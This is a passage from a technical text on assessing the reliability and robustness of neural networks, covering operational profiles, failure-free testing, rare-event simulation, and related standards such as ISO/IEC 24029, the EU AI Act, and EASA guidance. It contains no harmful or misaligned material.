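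Somebody still has to choose the acceptable probability of failure, such as one in 10,000. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators already use. British practice requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, given the cost of reducing it further. French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and American rules for medical devices are similar. For many systems that contain trained networks, Dong and colleagues consider average human performance a promising benchmark. A fair comparison would give people the same incomplete records as the network, since doctors also make more mistakes when blood results are missing.

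### What counts as a failure

Reliability engineers ask how often a system fails in use, so they first have to define failure. It may be any wrong answer from a classifier, or an error above a stated size from a network that returns a number. Some wrong answers matter more than others. Dong and colleagues give the example of traffic lights, where taking red for green is dangerous and other mistakes only affect performance. A developer can calculate a separate rate for each kind of mistake. If the software can refuse doubtful cases, the developer also has to decide whether a refusal counts as a failure.

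The probability of failure per input is then

λ = Σ (share of inputs of kind i) × (failure rate for kind i)

The shares make up the operational profile, which records how often each kind of input occurs in use.

| Kind of input | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |
| One value missing | 8% | 6% | 0.48% |
| One outlier | 2% | 30% | 0.60% |
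| All inputs | 100% | | 2.88% |

The unweighted average of the three failure rates is 12.7 per cent, more than four times the correct figure. This is because outliers count for a third of the average but make up a fiftieth of all inputs.

Unweighted averages can also mislead a developer about what to repair. In this example, the overall failure rate would fall by 0.56 percentage points if outliers failed as rarely as clean inputs, and by 0.90 points if the failure rate on clean inputs fell from 2 to 1 per cent. In the unweighted average, however, fixing the outliers would produce a much larger improvement. Outliers may still deserve priority if their failures do more harm.

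The mix of tests in a benchmark can introduce a similar bias. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) calls two kinds of image damage overlapping if networks that perform well on one tend to perform well on the other. A benchmark that includes several overlapping kinds gives them too much weight. If a tester averages three noise tests and one test with missing inputs, noise accounts for three quarters of the score, however common it is in actual use.

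### From the failure rate back to the pass mark

The profile also shows how large a performance drop the developer can accept. In the example, a gap raises the failure rate by 4 points and an outlier raises it by 28, so the overall rate is

2 + 0.08 × 4 + 0.02 × 28 = 2.88 per cent

If the limit for the whole system is 3 per cent and outliers stay as they are, gaps may add at most 0.44 points. Since 8 per cent of inputs have a gap, the largest acceptable drop for those inputs is 0.44 / 0.08 = 5.5 points. If 20 per cent of inputs had a gap, the largest acceptable drop would be about 2.2 points. A 4-point drop is therefore acceptable at one clinic but too large at another where staff leave more fields blank.

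These rates also have a margin of error. With 1,000 separate test cases of each kind, the 95 per cent interval for the overall rate is 2.88 ± 0.79 points. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the clean inputs, because they make up most of the profile. Dividing the 3,000 cases differently, into about 2,450 clean, 370 with a gap and 180 with an outlier, reduces the margin to 0.55 points. But 180 cases give only a rough failure rate for outliers, so a developer who also needs that figure has to test more of them.

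### What a test without failures proves

A network may show no failures on many representative cases and still have a true failure rate above zero. If that rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 300 correct answers in a row rule out failure rates of 1 per cent and above with 95 per cent confidence.

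If a network is tested on n cases without a failure, the upper limit on its probability of failure is about 3/n. To show that a network fails at most once in 10,000 cases, the tester therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a failure, and someone has to determine the right answer for each one.

Good networks also often fail the test. A network with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, will make at least one mistake in 300 cases 78 per cent of the time. After one mistake, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. The developer can instead plan a longer test that allows one mistake, which takes 473 cases for the same 1 per cent limit. If the developer changes the network after a mistake, the count starts again with new cases.

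"Representative" means that the cases follow the operational profile. With the profile in the table, 300 cases contain about six outliers, so even a perfect result provides little evidence about outliers alone. A defect that occurs once in 1,000 inputs and always causes a failure has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in the test. If all 300 cases have clean inputs, the result gives no limit on the probability of failure with real records.

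### Simulating rare failures

If the tester can simulate the defect, a computer can produce as many noisy inputs as needed. Adding small errors to a known case usually leaves the right answer unchanged, so nobody has to label the new inputs. But plain random sampling is slow when failures are rare. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 10 per cent takes 100 million runs of the network, because only one run in a million fails.

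Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a faster method called multilevel splitting. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method needs a score that shows how close each input is to causing a failure. For a classifier, the score can be the output for the strongest wrong class minus the output for the right class, so a negative score means a correct answer and a score of 0 or more means a failure. The steps are as follows:

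1. Draw 10,000 noisy versions of the input and calculate their scores.
2. Set a level that the highest 10 per cent of the scores reach.
3. Discard the inputs below this level and copy the others at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy in many small random steps. Choose the steps so that inputs keep their natural frequencies, and reject any step that takes the score below the level.
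5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level each time, until the level reaches 0.
6. Multiply the shares that reached each level.

A network might fail only when a thermometer reads too high by more than 4.75 times the standard deviation of its noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the first level is at 1.28 standard deviations, which 10 per cent of the errors exceed. Of those errors, 10 per cent exceed the second level, at 2.33. The remaining levels, set in the same way, are at 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. The probability of failure is therefore 10 per cent multiplied by itself over six levels, or one in a million. A tester could look this answer up in a table, but splitting also works when a network has many inputs and nobody knows which combinations make it fail.

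Most of the runs come from the small steps. Webb and colleagues made 1,000 steps for each copy, so the thermometer example would take about 50 million runs, half as many as plain sampling. The advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer. For a probability of one in 10 billion, splitting takes about 90 million runs, compared with a trillion for plain sampling.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had written 500 properties for this network and proved that it can violate 172 of them and always satisfies the other 328. Plain sampling, with 10 billion samples per property, found no violations for 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172, and neither method reported a violation where none exists. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for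 plain sampling.

They also tracked an image network during training with other researchers' method for making networks resist small changes to the pixels. Its resistance to moderate changes improved, but its resistance to larger ones began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data. A developer who repairs a network for one noise level should therefore measure its failure probability at higher levels too.

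A failure found by splitting proves that the network can fail. Finding none is weaker evidence that it can't, because the software stops and reports zero once its estimate drops below a preset tiny probability.

### Testing against a critical probability

A developer often needs to test only whether the failure probability is below a limit. ISO's draft includes this kind of test and again requires the tester to set the limit, called the critical probability, in advance. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) adapts splitting for this purpose. Its method can work with only two noisy inputs at a time. It repeatedly discards the input further from failure and replaces it with a modified copy of the other. The copy must score higher than the discarded input did. If no failure appears after a set number of replacements, the network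 passes for that case.

Making more replacements lowers the risk of passing a network wrongly. If the failure probability is exactly one in 10 billion, it takes about 46 replacements on average to reach a failure. After 64 replacements, only 1 per cent of tests would still have found no failure. With 40 runs of the network for each replacement, the test takes about 2,560 runs. Failure-free testing with random inputs would need about 46 billion runs for the same limit and confidence. The guarantee assumes that each replacement is practically independent of the input it came from. A limited number of small changes achieves this only approximately.

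Tit and colleagues compared their statistical test with a formal verifier, a program that tries to prove that no failure exists. They used 45 networks that give steering advice to unmanned aircraft and tested five properties for each, for a total of 225 combinations. The verifier reached no decision on 6 of these. The two methods agreed on 210 of the other 219. In the remaining 9, the statistical test passed a network that the verifier had shown could fail.

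Tit and colleagues attribute these 9 errors to their critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, which they say was not low enough. If they are right, the errors hardly matter for natural noise, because nobody will ever see such a rare event happen by chance, but they would matter if someone were deliberately searching for a failure. Another possible explanation is that the small changes never reached an isolated region of failures. Ten repetitions gave the same decisions, but this does not rule out that explanation, because the search may have missed the same region every time.

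They took 100 photographs that ResNet50, a widely used image network, had classified correctly, and added random noise to every pixel. With noise of up to 2 per cent of the brightness range, 81 pictures passed at a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵. With noise of up to 6 per cent, 59 passed. The other 41 failed because the test found their failure probability to be above 10⁻¹⁵. A picture with a failure probability of one in a billion would also fail, so failing the test doesn't mean that the network gets the picture wrong.

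Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, also estimate the probability that a random disturbance causes a wrong classification. All these methods can work from the network's outputs alone. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) also uses the network's gradients, which show the direction of a likely failure, and reports that its estimate is highly efficient.

A very small probability from a simulation depends completely on the noise in the simulation. Suppose a network fails once in 10¹⁵ readings in a simulation with bell-curve noise, but in use a stuck sensor affects one reading in 1,000. If the network fails on a tenth of those affected readings, its failure rate in use is one in 10,000, which is 100 billion times the simulated rate.

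### Combining local results with the operational profile

Rare-event simulation usually gives the failure probability near one particular case. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine many such local results into one rate for the whole profile:

1. Divide the range of possible inputs into cells so small that each should contain inputs with only one right answer. The distance between the closest known cases of different classes gives the largest safe size.
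2. Estimate how often inputs fall into each cell by placing a small bell curve around each recorded case, as in Bishop's novelty detector.
3. Take the right answer for each cell from the known cases in it. If a cell has no known cases, use the network's own most common answer. If it contains cases of different classes, count every input in it as a failure.
4. Draw random inputs in each cell and find the share that the network gets wrong.
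5. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of the profile, and add up the results.

They tried this on a problem with two inputs, set by Siemens Mobility, which gave 62,500 cells. The unweighted average of the failure rates was 0.30 per cent and the weighted rate was 0.49 per cent. The weighted rate was higher because inputs were common near the boundary between the classes, where the network made most of its mistakes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, weighting reduced the estimate from 10.7 to 3.7 per cent.

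The result for the two-input problem is probably too optimistic. On ordinary test cases the network was wrong 1.8 per cent of the time, nearly four times the weighted rate. One likely reason is the rule for empty cells. If the network is wrong everywhere in a cell without known cases, the method takes the wrong answer as the right one and records no failures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this rule makes a strong assumption about regions where the network does very badly. Their upper limit is only 0.001 points above their estimate, but it accounts only for random sampling error, not for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

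The number of cells is another obstacle. Dividing each input into 250 parts gives 62,500 cells for two inputs and about 10²⁴ for ten. For the handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues compressed the images to eight numbers and examined only the 170,000 most common cells. A developer whose network takes ten inputs could get a more practical estimate by using a few broad groups with real test cases in each, such as the three kinds of input in the earlier table.

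### Objections to a single failure rate

Nobody knows the operational profile exactly, especially before the network is in use. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers often collect balanced data, with similar numbers from every class, so the training data may not show how common each kind of input will be in use. But they say developers can still estimate the profile without labelled data, using expert judgement, simulations or records from an earlier system.

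In the earlier example, the failure rate exceeds 3 per cent if the share of outliers is above about 2.4 per cent instead of 2. If 2 per cent of a sample of 1,000 records are outliers, the margin of error is 0.9 percentage points, which is too wide to rule this out. With 10,000 records the margin is 0.3 points, which is just narrow enough. A developer can count only the defects that are visible in a record, so the profile will understate typing errors that produce plausible values unless someone compares a sample of records with the original documents.

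Another objection is that real cases are rarely independent. A stuck sensor may spoil thousands of readings in a row, and several records from one patient may contain the same mistake. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) refers to a study by Strigini of how correlation between successive failures affects reliability tests. The effect can be large. If 300 cases come from 30 patients with ten records each, and failures within a patient have a correlation of 0.5, a standard formula gives

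300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 independent cases

The upper limit after a test without failures is then roughly 5 per cent instead of 1.

The remedy is to take cases from different patients, instruments and days, or to count larger units, such as patients or journeys. Counting larger units also shows how failures cluster. A failure rate of 1 per cent could mean one wrong reading in a hundred, which an operator might ignore, or three and a half days a year on which every reading is wrong.

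The way people use a system also changes. If only the frequency of each defect changes, the developer can calculate a new total from the measured failure rates without running the network again. For example, if the share of outliers doubles from 2 to 4 per cent and the share of clean inputs falls by 2 percentage points, the overall failure rate rises from 2.88 to 3.44 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the profile continuously from incoming data, with software that detects sudden changes. If the defects themselves change, for example because a new sensor fails in a different way, the tester has to measure the failure rates again.

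### Faults inside the network

Even when its inputs are correct, a system can fail because part of the network is damaged. Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka (1994), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks*, a report for the US Air Force, studied such damage in networks built as hardware. They considered connections that break, lose strength or get stuck at their maximum, and units that die or always give their highest output. They excluded noisy data from their definition of a fault and noted that a network that handles noisy inputs well may not tolerate faults, and vice versa.

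Spreading the work over 100 hidden units protects against the loss of one unit but not against a wrong input, which reaches them all. Conversely, if a network averages the readings of 100 thermometers and passes the average through a single hidden unit, independent errors largely cancel, but the network loses the average if that unit fails.

Mehrotra and colleagues found that some well-known networks depended heavily on single units. In one network, which had six inputs and two hidden units and checked whether a pattern was symmetrical, losing one unit was catastrophic. Training a larger network in the usual way didn't solve the problem. This contradicts the popular 1980s argument that a network with many units automatically tolerates the loss of one. Spare units help only if training spreads the work among them, and standard backpropagation isn't designed to do that.

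Mehrotra and colleagues measured fault tolerance by damaging a network's weights and recording how much the output changed. This resembles a test with degraded inputs, except that the tester degrades the weights instead. A network with ten inputs, 20 hidden units and one output has 241 connections, counting the constants, so a tester can break each one in turn. A computer can also test all 28,920 pairs.

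Their repairs also differ from those for bad inputs. They changed the training rule to penalise large weights, removed units that contributed nothing to fault tolerance, and added new ones to share the work of critical units. Copying a unit reduces the harm from losing it but doesn't help with a mistyped input.

Damage to weights still matters for networks that run on special hardware or in harsh conditions. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that researchers have studied this damage much less than deliberate attacks on the inputs.

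A developer can include internal faults in the failure rate, but has to allow for how long they last, because a dead unit affects every case until someone replaces it, whereas a typing error affects only one record. If a unit fails once a year and the repair takes three days, the fault affects 0.8 per cent of the year's cases. If the damaged network is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the overall failure rate in the example rises from 2.88 to about 3.1 per cent, above the 3 per cent limit.

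## Robustness tests in validation, safety assessment and standards

A developer who has measured a network's failure rate usually has to convince others, such as a hospital that wants to buy the network or a regulator who has to approve it, that the rate is acceptable. Assessors divide their work into verification, or checking that a system meets its specification, and validation, or checking that it serves its intended use.

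A network can pass verification correctly but fail validation if its specification describes the wrong kind of missing data. With 0 as the fill-in value, the small network y = x₁ + x₂² meets its pass mark when x₂ is missing by chance, but not when x₂ is missing whenever it is above 1. If the specification covers only the first case and real records follow the second, the network meets the specification but misses its pass mark on real records.

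A tester applies the defects listed in the specification to verify a network, and defects that resemble those in real records to validate it. Developers also choose between versions of a network by testing them on cases they call a "validation set", but this is part of development and doesn't validate the finished system.

### The Aston and Lloyd's Register project

Lloyd's Register, which has certified ships and other equipment since 1760, expected in the mid-1990s that its clients would soon use neural networks in safety-related systems. It had no method for assessing them, so it asked Aston University in Birmingham to develop one. The work produced a paper by Nabney, Paven and colleagues, *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, and two master's theses, by Paven (1996) and Fischer (1997), both titled *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*.

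Nabney and colleagues compared two ways to model a ship's engine. A conventional programmer writes software to solve the engine's physical equations, while a neural-network developer trains a network on measurements from an engine. They likened the training software to a compiler, which translates readable code into machine code, and the trained weights to the machine code. An assessor can check the training software by ordinary methods, but has to judge the weights statistically because nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. The researchers thought this might even be an advantage, because safety arguments usually set a limit on the probability of failure.

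They divided a project into six phases. The table adds checks on the inputs from the paper and the theses.

| Phase | What an assessor can check about the inputs |
|---|---|
| Problem definition | The specification gives the range of each input and any values that could lead to danger |
| Data collection | The data come from the conditions in which people will use the network |
| Preliminary data analysis | The developer has looked for missing values, outliers and noise, and has justified how the project treats them |
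| Model development | The design includes a way to flag novel inputs and a range of likely values for each output |
| Integration | The software that prepares the inputs works, both alone and with the network |
| Operation and maintenance | The inputs still resemble the training data, and the accuracy still meets the specification |

Development often returns to an earlier phase, for example when a test shows that the data lack a certain kind of case. Collecting and preparing data can take up to 40 per cent of development time, according to Nabney and colleagues, who cite the *Best Practice Guidelines for Neural Computing Applications*, which Britain's Department of Trade and Industry issued in 1994.

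The assessors examined both how the developers had worked (the process) and how well the network performed (the product). Nabney and colleagues considered neither sufficient alone. Assessors need the project's records to find out whether a good test score was the best of ten attempts on the same test set. They also need to test the network, because careful work can still produce a poor one.

The documentation had to include the data and the random starting values so that others could repeat the training. The researchers treated data as part of the program. On that view, anyone who deletes all the incomplete records has changed the program and should document the change.

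### The sleep monitor

The first case study was Questar, a commercial product that Oxford University developed with Oxford Instruments. It used a neural network to detect sleep disorders from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. An expert needed about an hour to chart one night of sleep in 30-second steps. Questar took ten seconds and gave a wakefulness score for every second of the night.

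Nabney and colleagues praised the testing, which compared the network with experts' charts on 7,200 samples and included trials under clinical conditions. The developers had also saved their commands in files so anyone could repeat the experiments. But they had set the performance targets only at the end of the project, when they already knew roughly what the network could do. They also hadn't asked clinicians which mistakes were most harmful.

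The assessors also found three weaknesses that concern unusual inputs:

- The network tended to classify novel data as wakefulness, and the product had no check that would warn the clinician.
- The developers had calculated confidence measures such as error bars, which give a range of likely values around an output, but these measures didn't hold up on new data.
- Nobody had examined how different types of EEG recorder would affect the results.

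If an electrode comes loose for five minutes and the network classifies the signal as wakefulness, the chart will show five minutes of wakefulness in a patient who may have been asleep. A tester could measure this effect by inserting signals from loose electrodes into recordings of known sleep and counting how many seconds change to "awake". Tests that use only good recordings can't reveal this error, however many samples they contain.

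Error bars need a separate test, and Paven advises checking that they contain the right answer as often as they should. With 95 per cent error bars and 1,000 test cases, the right answer should fall outside the bars in about 50 cases. If it does so in 150, the bars are too narrow, and a clinician who relies on them will trust the network too much. The developer should repeat this check on the degraded test set, because error bars that are right for clean inputs may not widen when an input is faulty.

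### The engine project

The second case study was at an early stage. Aston was working with SAGEM, a maker of engine management systems, on a network that would help set the ignition timing and fuel injection of a car engine. Existing systems looked up these settings in tables. Engineers typically divided each input, such as load or speed, into 16 bands, so a table with three inputs had 4,096 cells. They had measured only some of the cells, and the software interpolated linearly between them. The network was to replace this interpolation with a smooth function.

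The developers had studied error bars thoroughly but assumed that the noise in their data followed a bell curve with the same spread everywhere. They had not checked this assumption or how much the network depended on it.

A wrong noise assumption can be hard to notice in an overall score. Suppose the measurements have a standard deviation of 1 degree at low speed and 3 degrees at high speed, with half of the cases at each. A developer who assumes equal noise will estimate a standard deviation of about 2.2 degrees and draw 95 per cent error bars of about 4.4 degrees either side of the output. Over all cases the bars contain 93 per cent of the measurements, which looks nearly right, but at high speed they contain only 86 per cent.

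Fischer recommends checking such an assumption with the residuals, the differences between the network's outputs and the measured answers. The tester sorts the residuals and plots them against the values that a bell curve would give. If the assumption holds, the points lie on a straight line. He demonstrated this with a network trained on a sine wave for inputs between 0.1 and 0.4. The points lay on the line for inputs in that range. When he tested the network on inputs between 0 and 0.7, the largest residuals moved away from the line because the network was extrapolating.

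He also suggests the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the observed and expected shares of residuals below any given value. With 1,000 residuals, a gap above about 4.3 percentage points is evidence against the assumed curve. That limit is too lenient if the tester estimated the curve's spread from the same residuals. Both checks can show that the noise model is wrong, but not whether the noise entered through the inputs or the measured answers.

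The case studies show that the guidelines could find real faults. They don't show that networks which pass the assessment fail less often, because nobody followed a group of assessed networks into use. Assessors from Lloyd's Register took part, but the assessment wasn't fully independent because Aston staff were developing the engine network. The lead engineers of both projects found the procedure convincing, though two opinions are weak evidence.

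### Advice on missing values and outliers

Paven warns against discarding incomplete records, giving the example of a sensor that returns no reading above a certain value. Discarding the records with missing readings would remove exactly the high values. Filling in the mean keeps these records but can introduce errors, which the developer may not notice if the test set has been filled in the same way.

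He therefore asks whether developers should exclude all filled-in records from the test set. This depends on what the test is for. Filled-in inputs belong in a degraded test set if the installed software will use the same fill-in rule, but not in a clean test set. Filled-in values are most misleading when they serve as the right answers. If a developer fills gaps in a temperature record with straight lines and then scores forecasts against them, a network that predicts straight lines will look accurate.

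Paven recommends removing outliers that are errors but keeping those that record rare machine failures, although the two can look the same. A network trained without examples of such failures will have to extrapolate when one occurs. He also advises looking for outliers before pre-processing, which can hide them. For example, if the software averages thermometer readings of 80 and −40 degrees, the network receives an ordinary value of 20.

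Paven's thesis also covers inputs that depend on judgement, such as an inspector's grade of a machine's wear on a scale from "no wear" to "critical wear". Paven notes that such grades can be very subjective and advises developers to analyse them carefully before using them as inputs. Developers could start by having two inspectors grade the same machines separately and running the network on both sets of grades.

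The mix of cases in the test set may also differ from the mix in use. Paven corrects for this by weighting each test case by how common such inputs are in use, divided by how common they are in the test set. This is the same idea as the operational profile. Suppose half of the test cases have a gap, compared with 8 per cent of the records in use. Each case with a gap then gets a weight of 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.16, and each complete case gets 0.92 / 0.5 = 1.84.

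### Following input noise through the layers

Most error bars of the time allowed for noise in the measured answers but treated the inputs as exact. Fischer describes a way to include input noise, which he calls the perturbation model. It applies the first-order rule for output variance to one layer at a time, and it also allows for uncertainty in the weights. For a unit with one input, the formula is

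output variance ≈ slope² × (weight² × input variance + input² × weight variance)

where the slope is that of the unit's function at the current sum. Take a tanh unit with an input of 0.25 and a weight of 2, so that the sum is 0.5 and the slope is 0.79. If the input and the weight each have an uncertainty of 0.1, the bracket is 0.04 + 0.0006. Nearly all of the output's uncertainty of 0.16 then comes from the input noise.

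The next layer receives these errors as input noise. The tester has to track how the errors are correlated, because several units usually receive the same faulty input. If two units respond alike and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the errors from the shared input cancel. A tester who treated them as independent would instead expect an error of about 0.22.

An assessor should be careful with how Fischer's thesis calculates the uncertainty of the weights from the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the training error curves as the weights change. Fischer uses the Hessian itself in some places and its inverse in others. The inverse is correct, because the data leave little doubt about a weight when the training error curves sharply. With a curvature of 100 in suitable units, the variance is 0.01, but the uninverted formula gives 100.

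Fischer also states that developers who add noise during training must turn it off for the test set. This is correct for measuring performance on clean inputs, but the assessment guidelines in his appendix include no later step in which the tester deliberately adds noise to the test set or deletes values from it. The guidelines call for representative test data, pass marks for each test, and evidence that the developers' assumptions hold. They also suggest sensitivity analysis, changing an assumption to see how much the result depends on it. An assessor could have used this suggestion to justify a test with degraded inputs, but the guidelines didn't require one.

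### From a failure probability to a safety case

A safety case is a document that uses evidence to argue that an installation will be acceptably safe throughout its life. To include neural networks in safety cases, Fischer used the safety integrity levels in the 1995 draft of the international standard IEC 1508. Each level is a range for the probability that a system fails to perform its function when needed. The last column applies the 3/n rule from the previous section to the upper end of each range.

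| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Cases without a failure needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Fischer proposed calculating the probability of failure from the error bars. For each input, the developer finds the probability that the true value lies beyond a danger limit, then averages these probabilities over the inputs that occur in use.

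The result depends strongly on whether the error bars include input noise. Suppose a network predicts a pressure that is 3 units below the danger limit, and the true pressure varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of exceeding the limit is 0.13 per cent, which is in the range for level 2. If the developer left out sensor noise, and including it raises the standard deviation to 1.5, the probability is 2.3 per cent, which meets only level 1.

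Fischer concludes that his probability takes every source of hazard into account. This is an overstatement, because he also writes that no existing method for error bars covers all sources of error. He argues that developers can deal with missing data before calculating the error bars, so that missing data no longer cause uncertainty. But a filled-in value is still a guess. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ is missing, filling in 0.8 leaves the small network with a root mean square error of 1.14, and error bars calculated as if 0.8 were a measurement omit this error. Fischer had not yet tried the calculation on an industrial example and listed this as future work.

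### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series added

International standards specifically for the robustness of neural networks came much later. ISO and the IEC, its sister organisation for electrical standards, published the first part of the 24029 series in 2021. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It surveys statistical and formal methods, as well as empirical methods such as field trials.

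Part 2, published in 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods, which try to prove a property for every input in a stated region. Random sampling cannot give the same certainty. For the small network, one line of arithmetic proves that if x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.7 and 0.9, the output must lie between 0.9 + 0.7² = 1.39 and 1.1 + 0.9² = 1.91.

Proofs are harder when an input affects the output by several routes. For example, when x₂ is between 0.7 and 0.9, x₂ − x₂² is between 0.09 and 0.21. A program that calculates the range of each term separately gets a range of −0.11 to 0.41, so it can't prove that the result is always positive. These errors can build up from layer to layer, which is one reason formal verifiers sometimes reach no decision. A proof also covers only the stated input region, so a proof for noise of up to 0.1 doesn't apply to a larger error,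 such as a misplaced decimal point.

Part 3 covers the statistical measures described in the previous section. By June 2026 it had reached the final draft stage, when national standards bodies vote on the text before publication. The draft sets duties from the start of a project through to monitoring in use, including writing down the domain of use and setting the threshold in advance.

For a clinic's network, the team would first record which blood results may be missing and in what share of cases. It would then choose the largest acceptable drop in performance and run the tests. Once the network is in use, staff would compare the actual share of missing results with the recorded share. If the share rises, they would recalculate the overall failure rate and check that the clinic can still accept it.

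### Why robustness comes under reliability

ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, extends an existing list of software qualities to cover the qualities an AI system should have. It places robustness under reliability, the ability to keep performing a function under stated conditions for a stated time. Giving correct results is a separate quality in the list.

A network's score on clean inputs is separate from its drop in performance when inputs are degraded. A buyer who sees only a robustness figure can't tell whether the network was accurate on clean inputs.

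The older list included fault tolerance, which concerns faults in the hardware or software. A mistyped age is neither, because the program and the computer both work correctly, and this is a good reason for a separate entry.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This covers both a clerk's typing error and a wrong value from a sensor. The article mentions backup systems as one way to achieve robustness and deals with deliberate attacks separately, under cybersecurity.

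Article 15 of the EU AI Act gives no figure for an acceptable drop in performance, so developers have to choose a pass mark and justify it. Article 9 requires them to define measures and probability thresholds that suit the system's purpose before they test against them. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the accuracy and robustness that the developer has tested, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. For example, the supplier of a lender's credit model might have to explain how much accuracy falls when applicants estimate their income.

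These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit checks and pricing of life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
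| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards supporting the Act were late. But the new dates are fixed, so developers can't count on another delay if the standards are still unfinished. According to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, the legal framework for these standards and for conformity assessment has applied since 2 August 2026. A developer who follows a standard can presume that the system meets the corresponding requirements only if the EU has officially recognised the standard for this purpose, and publication by ISO alone doesn't give it that status.

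According to The Legal 500, a system on the market before the relevant date is subject to the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A developer who later retrains an old network to handle missing inputs should check whether the retraining counts as a significant design change.

### A stability test in aviation

Guidance for a single industry can be more specific. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to check a trained model's stability separately from its robustness in adverse conditions. A model is stable if small changes in its inputs, such as sensor noise, cause only small changes in its output. Adverse conditions include unusual cases at the edge of the intended domain.

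The agency wants applicants to check stability across the whole domain in which the model will operate. The small network shows why one test point isn't enough. Suppose the output may change by at most 0.3 when each input is wrong by up to 0.1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8, the largest change is 0.27, so the network passes. At x₂ = 2, the largest change is 0.51, so the network fails, and an applicant who tested only typical cases would miss this failure.

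An alarm that correctly switches from 0 to 1 at a pressure limit will always fail a strict stability test near that limit, so the developer has to decide how close to the limit the requirement should apply.

### How much the standards owe to earlier practice

Nabney and colleagues cite Bishop's 1994 paper when they recommend novelty detection for safety-critical networks. Both theses refer to the draft of IEC 1508, which later became IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems. The vocabulary of safety integrity levels has therefore remained in use since the Aston project.

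A link between the Aston guidelines and the ISO/IEC 24029 series is much harder to establish. Both include a written specification, pass marks and monitoring in use. But the first version of the guidelines wasn't public, because Paven had to leave it out of his thesis for confidentiality. Fischer printed only the sections he had revised a year later.

A simpler explanation for the similarities is that both groups started from conventional software engineering and could have arrived at similar rules without reading each other's work. Nabney and colleagues state that they took their basic principles from the assessment of conventional software, and ISO/IEC 25059 extends a quality model for conventional software. The early experiments with noisy lemonade gauges and mortgage data resemble a modern robustness assessment even more closely, because the researchers changed the inputs and measured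 the loss, but resemblance alone doesn't show that the standards' writers knew of them.
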